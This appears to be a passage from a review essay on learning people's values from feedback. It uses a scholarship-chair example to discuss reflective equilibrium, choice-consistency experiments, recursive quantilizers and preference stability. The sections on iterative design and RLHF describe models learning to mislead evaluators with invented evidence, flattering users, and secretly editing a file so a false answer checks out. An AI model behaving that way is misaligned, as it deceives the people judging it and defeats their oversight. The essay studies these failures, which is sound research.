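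The process must eventually stop, because no step lowers the score and the number of combinations of rule and judgements is finite. But it needn't stop at the best combination. In the last row the chair's score is 0.80, and she could reach 0.90 only by changing both the rule and her judgement of Farid. Changing only the rule gives 0.75 and changing only the judgement gives 0.45, so if she makes one change at a time, she stays at 0.80. The full model can also have more than one equilibrium, and the process can stop at one that isn't the best.

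It also isn't obvious how to choose the weights. If simplicity had a weight of 0.2 and faithfulness 0.3, the rule with the exception would score slightly higher, at about 0.87 against 0.85.

A defender of the view can accept that there are several equilibria. If the chair would endorse any of the three specifications after thinking it through, each is a reasonable account of what she wants, and the system could show her all three so that her choice doesn't depend on the order of the files. Wider reflection would also help her choose. If the donor set up the fund to relieve hardship, that would favour the first row, while good evidence that students with Farid's record rarely graduate would count against it. She may still find more than one rule acceptable after considering all this, and Farid's award depends on which one she picks.

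### Do people change the rule or the choice?

Economists have run experiments close to this procedure, in which the principles are the axioms of decision theory and the cases are choices between lotteries. One axiom, transitivity, rules out circular preferences. People often violate these axioms, and economists have long disagreed about whether the violations are mistakes.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked the people who made them. Their experiment had three parts:

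1. Participants saw six axioms, explained with coloured circles, and decided for each one whether it should make a choice on their behalf or whether they would rather choose for themselves. Real money depended on the answer.
2. They chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had designed so that people were likely to violate the axioms.
3. They saw each axiom they had adopted next to the choices that violated it. They could change the choices, give up the axiom, do some of both, or leave the conflict alone.

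Participants adopted the axioms about 85% of the time. To check that they weren't agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in reversed axioms, such as one under which a person who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Participants adopted those about 10% of the time. In the online appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 60.0% of participants adopted all six genuine axioms and 64.5% adopted none of the reversed ones.

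Participants who wanted an axiom to determine their lottery choices violated it about as often as those who didn't. When participants saw that their choices conflicted with an axiom they had adopted, they changed the choices in 47% of cases and gave up the axiom in only 13%. In just over a third, they kept both.

When people settled a conflict, they usually kept the principle and revised the case. I expect the chair to do this less often with "need first", because circular preferences are hard to defend, whereas a rule about need has obvious exceptions. The participants also couldn't add an exception to an axiom, which is the first thing the chair would try.

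A shorter online version tested one axiom. People were more likely to bring their choices into line with it if they had lower scores on the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether someone stops to check a tempting wrong answer. Those who changed their choices to fit the axiom also decided very quickly. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the speed may show a strong preference, but they call this analysis only suggestive. The speed could also mean that some people see a conflict on the screen and resolve it without much thought.

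Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and 237 of them came back two to four weeks later to make the choices again. The students faced the same choice in different forms. For instance, one screen showed a gamble in stages and another showed the same gamble with the overall odds worked out. Among the students who came back, 26.1% had at first answered those two versions differently.

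The researchers then put both answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same thing in both or differently. The students had not adopted a general rule beforehand, so they could reject a principle only by saying that different answers made sense in that pair. They could change one answer, both, or neither. About half the time, the researchers showed them answers that were already consistent, to see how often people change an answer just because someone asks about it.

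| Among the 237 students who came back | Result |
|---|---|
| Revised answers that were inconsistent | 46.0% |
| Revised answers that were already consistent | 1.9% |
| Inconsistencies, as a share of those possible, at the start | 22.4% |
| Inconsistencies at the end of the second session | 8.4% |
| Circular preferences, as a share of those possible, at the start | 38.1% |
| Circular preferences at the end of the second session | 5.3% |

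For one axiom, which says roughly that outcomes that can no longer happen shouldn't affect a choice, the students' inconsistencies didn't fall at all over the two sessions. This is some evidence that the students weren't simply giving the researchers the consistency they seemed to want, although Benjamin and colleagues accept that any procedure of this kind puts some pressure on people to be consistent.

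Benjamin and colleagues also estimated how much random error the answers contained and how much risk the students were willing to take. The variance of the random error fell by 70%, while the average attitude to risk showed no systematic change. Their estimates of that average are noisy, but these results are what we would expect if reflection mostly removed slips. If reflection had led the students to adopt a new attitude to risk, the average would probably have moved.

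There is little evidence beyond these two experiments. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, a 2026 working paper, counts only a handful of studies of this question and notes that the two main approaches both involve some "education" or "preaching". Both experiments also tested whether reflection makes people consistent, but the chair could be consistent in any row of her table.

### A system that prompts people to reflect

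Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system that takes people through something like this process. They call it Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. The user names a value, such as respect, and the system learns what that person means by it:

1. The system sorts more than a thousand recordings of an agent's behaviour into groups and shows the user a typical one from each. The user says whether the agent acts respectfully, and why.
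2. A language model guesses which features the user relies on and suggests others to consider. The user replies, and can go back and judge the first recordings again.
3. The system looks through further recordings for the one it is least sure about and asks the user to judge it. If it gives "respectful" a probability of 0.55 and "disrespectful" 0.45, it is very unsure, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it hardly needs to ask.
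4. The language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour on the user's behalf.

In step 2, the system puts a principle into words and the user checks it against cases, as Goodman recommended. For "respect", the system might suggest that the user cares whether an agent stays in its own orchard, then prompt the user to say whether the agent should also pick up litter.

Blair and colleagues tested the system with 30 people and republished the results in a peer-reviewed paper, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples in a small grid of orchards treated its neighbours with respect. In the second, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should swerve when somebody would be harmed either way. After the conversation, each person labelled 50 cases, and the researchers used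 20 of these to test the predictions.

| Method | Respect, 21 people | Driving, 9 people |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Judgements and explanations only, no reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| The same kind of network trained on everybody's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. People differed so much about respect that pooling their labels was useless. They used 12 features between them, and only two people relied on the same set. The dialogue did best on respect, after only four recordings per person. People agreed more on the driving dilemmas, where a simple network with 30 labels did much better than the dialogue.

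It is harder to say whether reflection produced the improvement over the second row. The dialogue also gave the language model more text about what the person thought, which would help even if nobody had reflected. In the 2024 version, Blair and colleagues say that the system without dialogue used only what people had said before the reflective step, but in the published version they say that it also chose cases by uncertainty, as in step 3. The two versions report the same accuracy figures but name different language models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5, both long out of date.

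People labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so if the dialogue had changed their idea of respect, explanations from before the change would predict the labels less well.

Only seven of the 21 people in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, went back to judge the first recordings again, and the researchers allowed them to do so only once. In interviews, several people in the first study said the examples and suggestions had widened or sharpened their idea of respect, but others kept the view they came with. Since the dialogue also helped in the driving study, where almost nobody went back, Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people convey their values even when the values stay the same. The studies don't show whether anyone reached an equilibrium, because finding out would require letting people repeat the process until they had nothing left to change.

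### Feedback on how to take feedback

So far, the chair could revise her rule and her judgements, but not how the system interprets what she tells it. If the system treats one edit as approval of the rest of the list, she could object to that inference as well as to the list. She might write, "If I haven't commented on a name, assume I haven't read the file," or "Don't trust corrections I make late at night."

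Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, wants systems that can learn from advice like this. He calls the project learning normativity and models it on how people learn a language. Nobody can state all the rules of English, every speaker makes mistakes, and the experts disagree, yet children learn to tell correct usage from errors, including their teachers' errors. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, he lists what a system would need to learn values this way. It should treat no piece of feedback as certainly right and no statement of the goal as final. It should accept criticism of both its answers and how it reached them. Every part of the system should be open to criticism, including the part that interprets criticism.

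Two of his requirements are in tension. The system must be free to decide that a person meant something different from what she said, but it must never be able to explain away everything she says. For example, if the chair tells it to stop discounting her late corrections, it shouldn't be able to discount that instruction too because she wrote it at midnight.

His proposal handles this by repetition. People supply a pool of candidate systems they think are mostly safe and a simple scoring method that takes human feedback literally. A procedure called a quantilizer then picks at random from the top few per cent of the pool, rather than taking the highest scorer, which may have exploited errors in the scoring. The systems it picks supply the pool and the scoring for the next round, and they can read the feedback less literally. The rounds continue until another one would change nothing. In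 the ideal version, the chair never loses her influence, because her literal words always shape the first round, and the systems in later rounds can work out what she meant.

Like reflective equilibrium, this process ends when further revision has no effect. It also faces the old objection that if the system needs advice on how to interpret the chair's corrections, it also needs advice on how to interpret that advice, and so on without end. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* concedes that people can give explicit feedback at only so many levels. Demski answers that what the system learns at one level has to carry over to the others. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is useful whether the system is explaining the chair's rankings or her advice about them.

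This answer works only if people give good advice about how to interpret them, and that advice may be worse than their judgements of cases. For example, the chair might make the sensible-sounding rule "Ignore what I write late at night", then notice at midnight that the draft has left out an applicant. She would see at once that the rule was wrong for that case, but she probably wouldn't have thought of the case when she wrote the rule. But she may not need many levels. A system that understood roughly when to take her literally could be good enough for a scholarship committee, even if nobody had settled how it should learn to learn.

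Demski himself raises a more serious problem. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 would be disastrous, and the quantilizer picks from the top 1%. In the worst case, all the disastrous candidates are in that top 1%, so the chance of picking one is at most 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. That may be tolerable once, but the limit rises to about 10% after ten rounds and eventually becomes too high to be useful. Later rounds might get better at spotting disasters, but he has no argument that they would improve fast enough, and he has come to doubt that quantilizers are the right place to start. He also warns that in a practical version, where people add feedback along the way, a half-trained system could start ignoring that feedback on important matters because it is confident that the people are mistaken.

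### When the starting point is bad

Demski also expects that many systems of values are equally consistent, and that a process that starts near the wrong one will settle there. Philosophers have made the same complaint about reflective equilibrium. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone who starts out convinced that we are sometimes morally required to kill people at random. He applies the method without error, and his principles and judgements end up agreeing perfectly. His conclusions are still unreasonable, because the method worked from his initial convictions.

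If we refuse to let him start from that conviction, we need a standard for telling reasonable starting points from unreasonable ones. Kelly and McGrath argue that this standard would be responsible for much of what people credit to the method.

This could happen with drafts even if the chair were less extreme. Suppose she has always felt that applicants from one part of town are less deserving. She marks them down in each draft, the system writes a rule that fits her corrections, and she approves the rule when she reads it. Her principle agrees with her judgements from the start, so narrow reflection gives her no reason to change either.

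Wide reflection might give her a reason to revise both the rule and the judgements, for example if she believes that students from that part of town tend to drop out and the college's records show that they don't. Benjamin and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they treat reconsidered choices as closer to what people would prefer with full deliberation and no errors. But the records help only if her view depends on a factual mistake. If she cares less about those applicants, she can accept every fact and still keep the rule.

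Defenders of the view can reply that value learning is meant to find out what the principal wants, and that this chair does want something unfair. That is a reasonable reply, but her endorsement can settle what her specification is without settling whether a college should use it to award money, and the applicants she marks down had no part in the reflection.

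## The view that the process rewards what looks right

Suppose the system also writes a paragraph about each applicant, and the scholarship chair reads these paragraphs instead of the full files. She objects when a paragraph is vague, gives no reason for the ranking, or contradicts something she remembers. After a few rounds, every paragraph is clear, gives reasons, and is consistent with what she knows. But some of the reasons are false, because the system has learned to fill gaps in the files with plausible details. The chair doesn't object to these reasons because she doesn't know they are false.

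Neither a settled preference nor careful reflection would protect her from this, because in both cases she works from what she sees in the draft.

### How corrections can hide problems

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives the general argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). People solve most technical problems by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, but this works only for problems they can see. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers can do this by fixing faults or by making the software fail without reporting an error. They fix some faults at first, but over time more and more of the remaining faults produce no message, so the executive can't ask anyone to fix them.

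Wentworth thinks RLHF has the same effect. People reward what looks good to them, so training favours the kinds of mistake that people routinely overlook. This can happen without anyone intending it, and even if the system isn't very capable.

The argument has to show more than that the remaining flaws are hard to see. A proofreader who corrects every typo she notices leaves only the ones she missed, but the text is still better than before. The process does harm only if it turns visible flaws into hidden ones, as the developers do when they silence an error, or if it adds new hidden flaws. The chair's system adds one when it replaces "the file doesn't explain her grades" with an invented explanation.

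One commenter objected that Wentworth had set up a false dichotomy between worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails. The commenter argued that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so it could decide the outcome in cases of middling difficulty. Wentworth replied that companies already fix the problems their customers notice, and that extra research on RLHF would matter only in a narrow range of cases in the middle. His reply is about how researchers should spend their time, but the commenter is right that whether drafts are getting better depends on how much the corrections fix and how much they hide.

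### What happens when the best-looking draft wins

A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose each draft has a true quality $Q$, and the chair sees an apparent quality

$$A = Q + E,$$

where $E$ is her error in judging that draft. Both follow a bell curve around zero, they are independent, and they have the same variance. We can measure everything in standard deviations of true quality, so that 1 is a typical distance from the average draft.

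If the chair picks the draft that looks best, its expected true quality is

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2} \times \text{its apparent quality},$$

where $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the variances of quality and error. They are equal here, so on average half of the draft's apparent advantage is real.

Apparent quality has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the average. The best-looking of ten drafts therefore appears to be 1.41 × 1.54, or about 2.18, above average, but its true quality is about 1.09 above. With 100 drafts, the best-looking one appears to be about 3.55 above average, but its true quality is about 1.77 above.

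So under these assumptions, the chair gets a better draft by choosing from 100 than from ten, but she overestimates its quality by more. Even if her errors had a standard deviation twice that of true quality, the best-looking of 100 would still be 1.12 standard deviations above average in true quality.

### When true quality falls

True quality can fall if looking good comes at the expense of being good. In the bell-curve model, this happens when

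$$\rho\,\sigma_E < -\sigma_Q,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between error and true quality. The errors must vary more than quality does, and they must be strongly in favour of worse drafts. For example, an honest paragraph about a thin file may look weak, while an invented one looks thorough.

It can also fall if a few errors are very large. Suppose one draft in 100 cites a forged letter of support. That draft is really 2 below average but appears to be 10 above, and the chair judges all the others perfectly. A draft with a forged letter then wins whenever the batch contains one, which happens about 10% of the time in batches of ten and about 63% of the time in batches of 100.

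| How the chair errs | Best-looking of 10: appears | Best-looking of 10: really is | Best-looking of 100: appears | Best-looking of 100: really is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, same variance as quality | 2.18 | 1.09 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Errors twice as spread out as quality, correlation −0.8 | 2.06 | −0.69 | 3.36 | −1.12 |
| One draft in 100 contains a forgery | 2.35 | 1.20 | 7.26 | −0.35 |

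In the last row, true quality rises at first and then falls. A chair who tested the process on small batches would see it working and might reasonably conclude that larger batches would work better.

The model treats the drafts as a fixed pool, but a system that learns from approval also changes the pool. If the chair approves a forged draft and forgeries become ten times as common, a batch of only ten drafts will contain at least one forgery about 65% of the time.

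### Whether people notice the flaws

The problem is more serious the more often systems produce persuasive errors and the less often people catch them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to judge the results. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the full story, and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

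After the models were trained, people approved their outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were hardly more correct. People also accepted wrong outputs more often, by about 24 points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

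*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems with the original study's training. The code cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 87% of cases, and the reward model didn't see the story at all. In those cases, neither model could tell a true answer from a false one, so the model being trained could only learn to sound convincing.

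Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three set-ups with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72% (guessing would score 50%). When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with people.

Wen's team defends the design in a response published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They point out that people short of time can't check long documents either, and that many companies train on shortened inputs. This fairly describes the chair, who reads paragraphs instead of files. But Wen's team had claimed that standard training produces their results, and the re-run gives good reason to doubt that. The original experiment is still evidence that people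 accept more errors from a model trained to sound right, even when they can read the story themselves.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk. They say that training on feedback from users, rather than paid annotators, has already led production systems to mislead people. The chair is closer to a user than to a paid annotator. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes Sharma and colleagues' finding that people tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

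People notice some flaws more easily than others. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers watched videos of simulated robots and rated whether each had completed its task. For simple jobs like pressing a button, their ratings followed the benchmark score closely (correlation 0.78). For robots assisting patients, the correlation was only 0.36. Force is hard to see on video, and one robot that scored well at scratching an itch had pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

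The correlation was lower still for humanoid robots, at 0.26, but the raters weren't necessarily at fault. Nine of the 67 trained humanoid robots earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. A scripted robot could earn a similar reward for walking or crawling by hopping backwards or rocking in place. So the raters could see a flaw that the score didn't reflect. With only two raters, the exact correlations aren't very reliable.

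*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) comes closest to testing the argument about selection. Untrained people checked pairs of faces that recognition software had wrongly matched, and caught many of the errors. But they caught errors less than half as often at the software's strictest setting as at lower settings, presumably because the strictest setting passes only pairs that look very alike.

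The strict setting may still let through fewer errors overall. Suppose it passes 10 false matches instead of 100, while the reviewers' detection rate falls from 60% to 20%. Then 8 errors get past both checks instead of 40. But the reviewers are less likely to catch each false match that reaches them, so a high-stakes user would be wrong to assume that they are as good a safeguard as before.

### Adjusting the objective by trial and error

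In these experiments, people judged outputs, but people can also correct the specification directly. Engineers who use reinforcement learning often write a reward function, a formula that gives points for each situation, train a system on it, and adjust the points after seeing how the system behaves. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams who described how they designed their rewards for self-driving cars used some version of trial and error.

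In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning do this for an hour each. Participants had to train an agent to spend as many steps as possible not hungry on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose how many points the agent received for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, as well as the learning algorithm and its settings.

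Only 47% of participants submitted a reward function that described the task correctly for every position of the food and water. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% succeeded. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, half a point for being just one of the two, and −0.05 for being both. This works if the food is close, but if it is nine steps away, the agent arrives without becoming thirsty only about 39% of the time ($0.9^9$). The agent then earns more by staying at the water and collecting half a point a step while it goes hungry.

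Most participants used points to rank the four situations from worst to best. But a learning algorithm adds the points up over time, so a mediocre situation that the agent can stay in may be worth more than a good one that it has to travel to.

The participants also fitted their reward functions to a particular algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and had submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They tested every function these people had tried with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, an earlier function did much better than the submitted one with at least one of the algorithms. With one algorithm, one person's earlier function scored 138,092 and their submitted function scored 1,031.

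The 68% figure probably makes the participants look worse than they were. Booth and colleagues had told them that each participant's final agent would be trained with the algorithm that participant chose, and had offered a bonus for the best results, so it was reasonable to fit the points to that algorithm. Problems would arise if someone later took the formula as a statement of the goal and used it with a different algorithm.

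*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that systems should treat such a formula as evidence of what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. A system could then be cautious about a layout the designer might never have considered. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach.

### Repeated rounds of RLHF

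The reward model in RLHF has errors of its own. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the reward model's score keeps rising as training continues, while the score from the judge it imitates rises for a while and then often falls, as in the last row of the table above. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024), in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, attribute it mainly to optimisation producing outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. A model with low error on its training data can therefore still lead to high regret.

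Developers can respond by collecting new judgements of the latest outputs, retraining the reward model and starting again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a large reward model in place of the human judge and trained much smaller ones to imitate it.

In the first round, the judge's score eventually fell below zero as training pushed the language model further from its starting point. In later rounds, the small reward models agreed better with the judge, and with the best methods the score no longer collapsed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The best results came from keeping all the judgements from earlier rounds and restarting the language model from its original state each time. When training instead continued from the previous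 round's model, it often failed to remove faults learned earlier.

This is encouraging about one source of error, but it doesn't answer Wentworth's argument. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: an output's real quality, a person's rating of it, and a reward model's prediction of that rating. Repeated rounds bring the prediction closer to the rating. Wentworth's argument is about the gap between the rating and the real quality, and Wolf and colleagues' experiment had no such gap because the judge's score was correct by definition. If the judge had scored forged letters highly, more rounds would have trained the reward model to predict high scores for them.

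### Helping the judge

The main reply to this view is that the chair doesn't have to judge unaided. A second system could point out likely errors in each paragraph. The first system could link every statement to a document in the file, and split a claim such as "Amara worked thirty hours a week and still passed every exam" into two, so the chair can check one against the employer's letter and the other against the transcript.

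In the selection model, this help could make a large difference. If it halves the typical size of the chair's errors, the true quality of the best-looking of 100 drafts rises from 1.77 to 2.24 above average. Without help, she would need to choose from roughly 800 drafts to do as well. Help is even more valuable if it catches the forged letters, because true quality then keeps rising with the number of drafts.

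Help can also make a judge reject good work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured this using language models as judges. When the judges also saw a detailed account of how the work had been done, they missed none of the flawed work, down from 1.4%, but rejected 60% of the correct work, up from 39%.

Suppose half of 1,000 pieces of work are correct. Without the account, the judges miss 7 flawed pieces and reject 195 good ones. With it, they miss none and reject 300. The account prevents 7 misses but adds 105 false alarms, so it is worth having only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss may be that bad when the flaw is a forged letter, but not when it is a clumsy sentence. A simpler kind of help, labelling each piece of evidence with the option it was about, instead reduced false alarms by up to 32 points.

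False alarms don't have to be that common. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), language models supervised other models as they worked and could step in. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which prevented the most damage, stepped in on 2 of 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway, while GPT-6 Luna did so on 8. These needless interventions did almost no harm to the results. For the chair, a false alarm means a few minutes reviewing a file, but if there are too many, she may stop reading them.

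The judges in both studies were machines, and people may respond differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two experiments with people. Green and Chen (2019) gave participants an algorithm's score to help with pretrial decisions, and the participants' accuracy didn't improve. In a 2020 experiment, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. Both experiments gave people a verdict they could only accept or reject. A link to the employer's letter is different because the chair can open it and check for herself.

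Asking the system to check its own work isn't a reliable substitute. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking models "Are you sure?" made them change their answers in 4–11% of cases, although the question gave them no new information. If the chair questions a paragraph and the system rewrites it, she may have found an error, or the system may have dropped a correct statement because she seemed unhappy with it.

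Machine-written critiques also raise the original problem, because a system that learns to write critiques the chair finds convincing may learn to write ones that only look right. Wentworth gives the example of a medieval lord watching someone make gunpowder, which the lord has never heard of. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says the process lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, and letting them argue won't help him much. The chair can check a critique that points to something like a date on a transcript, but when a critique predicts which students will drop out, she is in much the same position as the lord.

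She can at least measure how well she catches errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes checking AI work in science by establishing the right answer independently, planting a known error, and seeing whether the reviewer finds it by recomputing quantities from the inputs. The chair could have a colleague plant 20 errors among the paragraphs. If she catches 12 of them, along with 6 real errors, her detection rate is 60%, which suggests there were about 10 real errors and she missed 4. This estimate is too low if the real errors are harder to spot than the planted ones. They probably are after several rounds of correction, for the same reason that the face-recognition errors were harder to spot at the strictest setting.

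### Taste, hidden facts and delayed effects

The argument has little force when the chair is judging the tone of an award letter. Whether the letter is warm enough for her depends almost entirely on how it sounds to her when she reads it carefully. Her approval still isn't quite conclusive, because people are prone to choice blindness, which *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) examines in feedback on AI. But a system that learns to write letters she likes has mostly learned what she wanted it to learn.

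In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters agreed less about whether a robot moved naturally (correlation 0.54) than about whether it had completed its task (0.83). Unlike disagreement about a task, which suggests that somebody is wrong, disagreement about style may only reflect different tastes, in which case the system should learn each person's taste separately.

Whether Amara really worked thirty hours a week doesn't depend on the chair's approval. The danger is greatest when the system can also influence the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* is a paper on evaluators who see only part of what a system does. A post about it describes a model that gives the answer its user wants and secretly changes a file to make the answer appear true. The user checks the file, finds that it matches, and gives a high rating. Links to sources protect the chair only if the system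 can't alter the sources.

Sometimes the relevant fact is available, but nobody thinks to look for it. Wentworth imagines asking an AI system for a cheap fusion generator that people can build at home. The generator works perfectly, and nobody asks whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb. Further drafts wouldn't reveal the danger, because the generator passes every test of how well it generates power.

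Other flaws take years to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test would have shown the harm it did to people over decades. Wentworth also quotes Paul Christiano, who contrasts persuading someone to vote for a candidate with helping him work out whether that candidate would bring about the society he wants. Trial and error can show what persuades him, because the result is quick and easy to measure, but the same method can't show what would help him judge the candidate.

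The chair has this problem if she wants the money to help students finish their degrees. She can approve a list in an afternoon, but she won't know for three or four years whether the students on it graduated. She could have the system record a prediction for each student and compare it with what happens. Even then, she would learn only how recipients did with the money, not how they would have done without it or how rejected applicants would have done with it.

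## Do people judge the same way twice?

The scholarship chair has ranked Amara above Ben. Next week, the system could show the chair the same two files again without reminding her of her answer. If she had a preference all along, she might make occasional mistakes, but her answers should become consistent with practice. If she forms preferences as she judges, her answers should depend on how the system asks and which other applicants it shows. If reflection determines what she wants, her answers should become consistent only after she has thought them through, not with practice alone.

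Response instability means giving different answers to the same case on different occasions. It is a problem for a drafting system because an objection from the chair could mean the specification is wrong, or only that she would have answered differently the day before.

### Repeated choices about kidney transplants

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each question described two fictional patients who needed a kidney when only one was available. Participants judged 60 pairs per session. Six of those pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in the first experiment and 52 in the second.

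In the second experiment, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs where nearly everybody agreed, and 86–88% of the time on three pairs that divided people. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. Wrong clicks can't explain much of this inconsistency, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Haste is also an unlikely cause, because on the divisive pairs people took longer over answers that differed from their usual one.

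Close calls explain more of the inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail and used those weights to score both patients in each pair. On the divisive pairs, people were more consistent when the gap between the two scores was larger (correlation 0.43).

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern for someone whose preference never changes. A chair whose weight on need is always 0.7 would still pick Ben over Amara 29% of the time, because she scores them only 0.9 apart. She would choose Amara 90% of the time only if the gap were about 2.2. Changing her answer on a close case therefore doesn't show that her preference has changed.

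The chair's judgments are also most needed in close cases. If one applicant has more need and better grades than another, her choice doesn't show how she trades the two off. A system can learn that only from pairs like Amara and Ben, where her answers are least reliable. She may also be indifferent between two such applicants and pick either one. That attitude is stable, but the people affected aren't indifferent, as Boerstler and colleagues point out about kidney patients.

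Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger version. Participants again judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to five sessions about two days apart on average. The patients differed on up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions. The results cover only these 404, who may have been more careful than the people who dropped out.

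On average, participants departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time. They were most consistent on the two pairs where seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent where the features were evenly divided. People changed their answers more often if they used more features in their decisions, and modestly more often if they took longer.

Keswani and colleagues argue that these patterns show the instability isn't just noise. The link with difficulty doesn't establish that, since random errors are also more common in close cases. Their evidence about how people's decision rules changed supports the claim better.

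### Did people's decision rules change?

Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 new pairs, correcting for agreement by chance. The predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart. The correlation was only −0.12, but random errors at a constant rate would have reduced agreement equally however far apart the sessions were, so this is some evidence that the way people chose really changed.

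The overall level of disagreement between sessions is harder to interpret. Boerstler and colleagues simulated a judge who applied one fixed rule to the same pairs their participants had seen. In the second experiment, models fitted to different sessions of this judge agreed on 88.6% of new pairs. Agreement was 79.6% for models of the same real participant and 73.4% for models of two different people. So 11.4 of the 20.4 points of disagreement between a person's own sessions would appear even if the person never changed their rule or made a mistake. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining 9 points as evidence that people changed their rules, but mistakes could also produce them, because the simulated judge made none.

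Keswani and colleagues divided their participants into four groups by whether their answers and their fitted rules were more or less stable than the median.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted rules | People | How their rules changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Started fairly simple and relied increasingly on the most important feature |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Started with more features and narrowed in the same way |
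| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their importance |

The groups come from a split at the median, so their sizes don't show how many people are unstable. But when Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each person's own choices, its predictions were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the last group than for the first. In the last group, errors also tended to increase with the number of questions since training.

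The participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, and the longest series of sessions lasted little more than a week on average. Doctors might be more consistent, and anyone's judgments might change more over a year.

There is less evidence about repeated judgements of AI output. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is a study of how assistants use what they remember about a person. Ten people in the study compared the same pairs of replies again after three days. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had first thought one reply slightly better.

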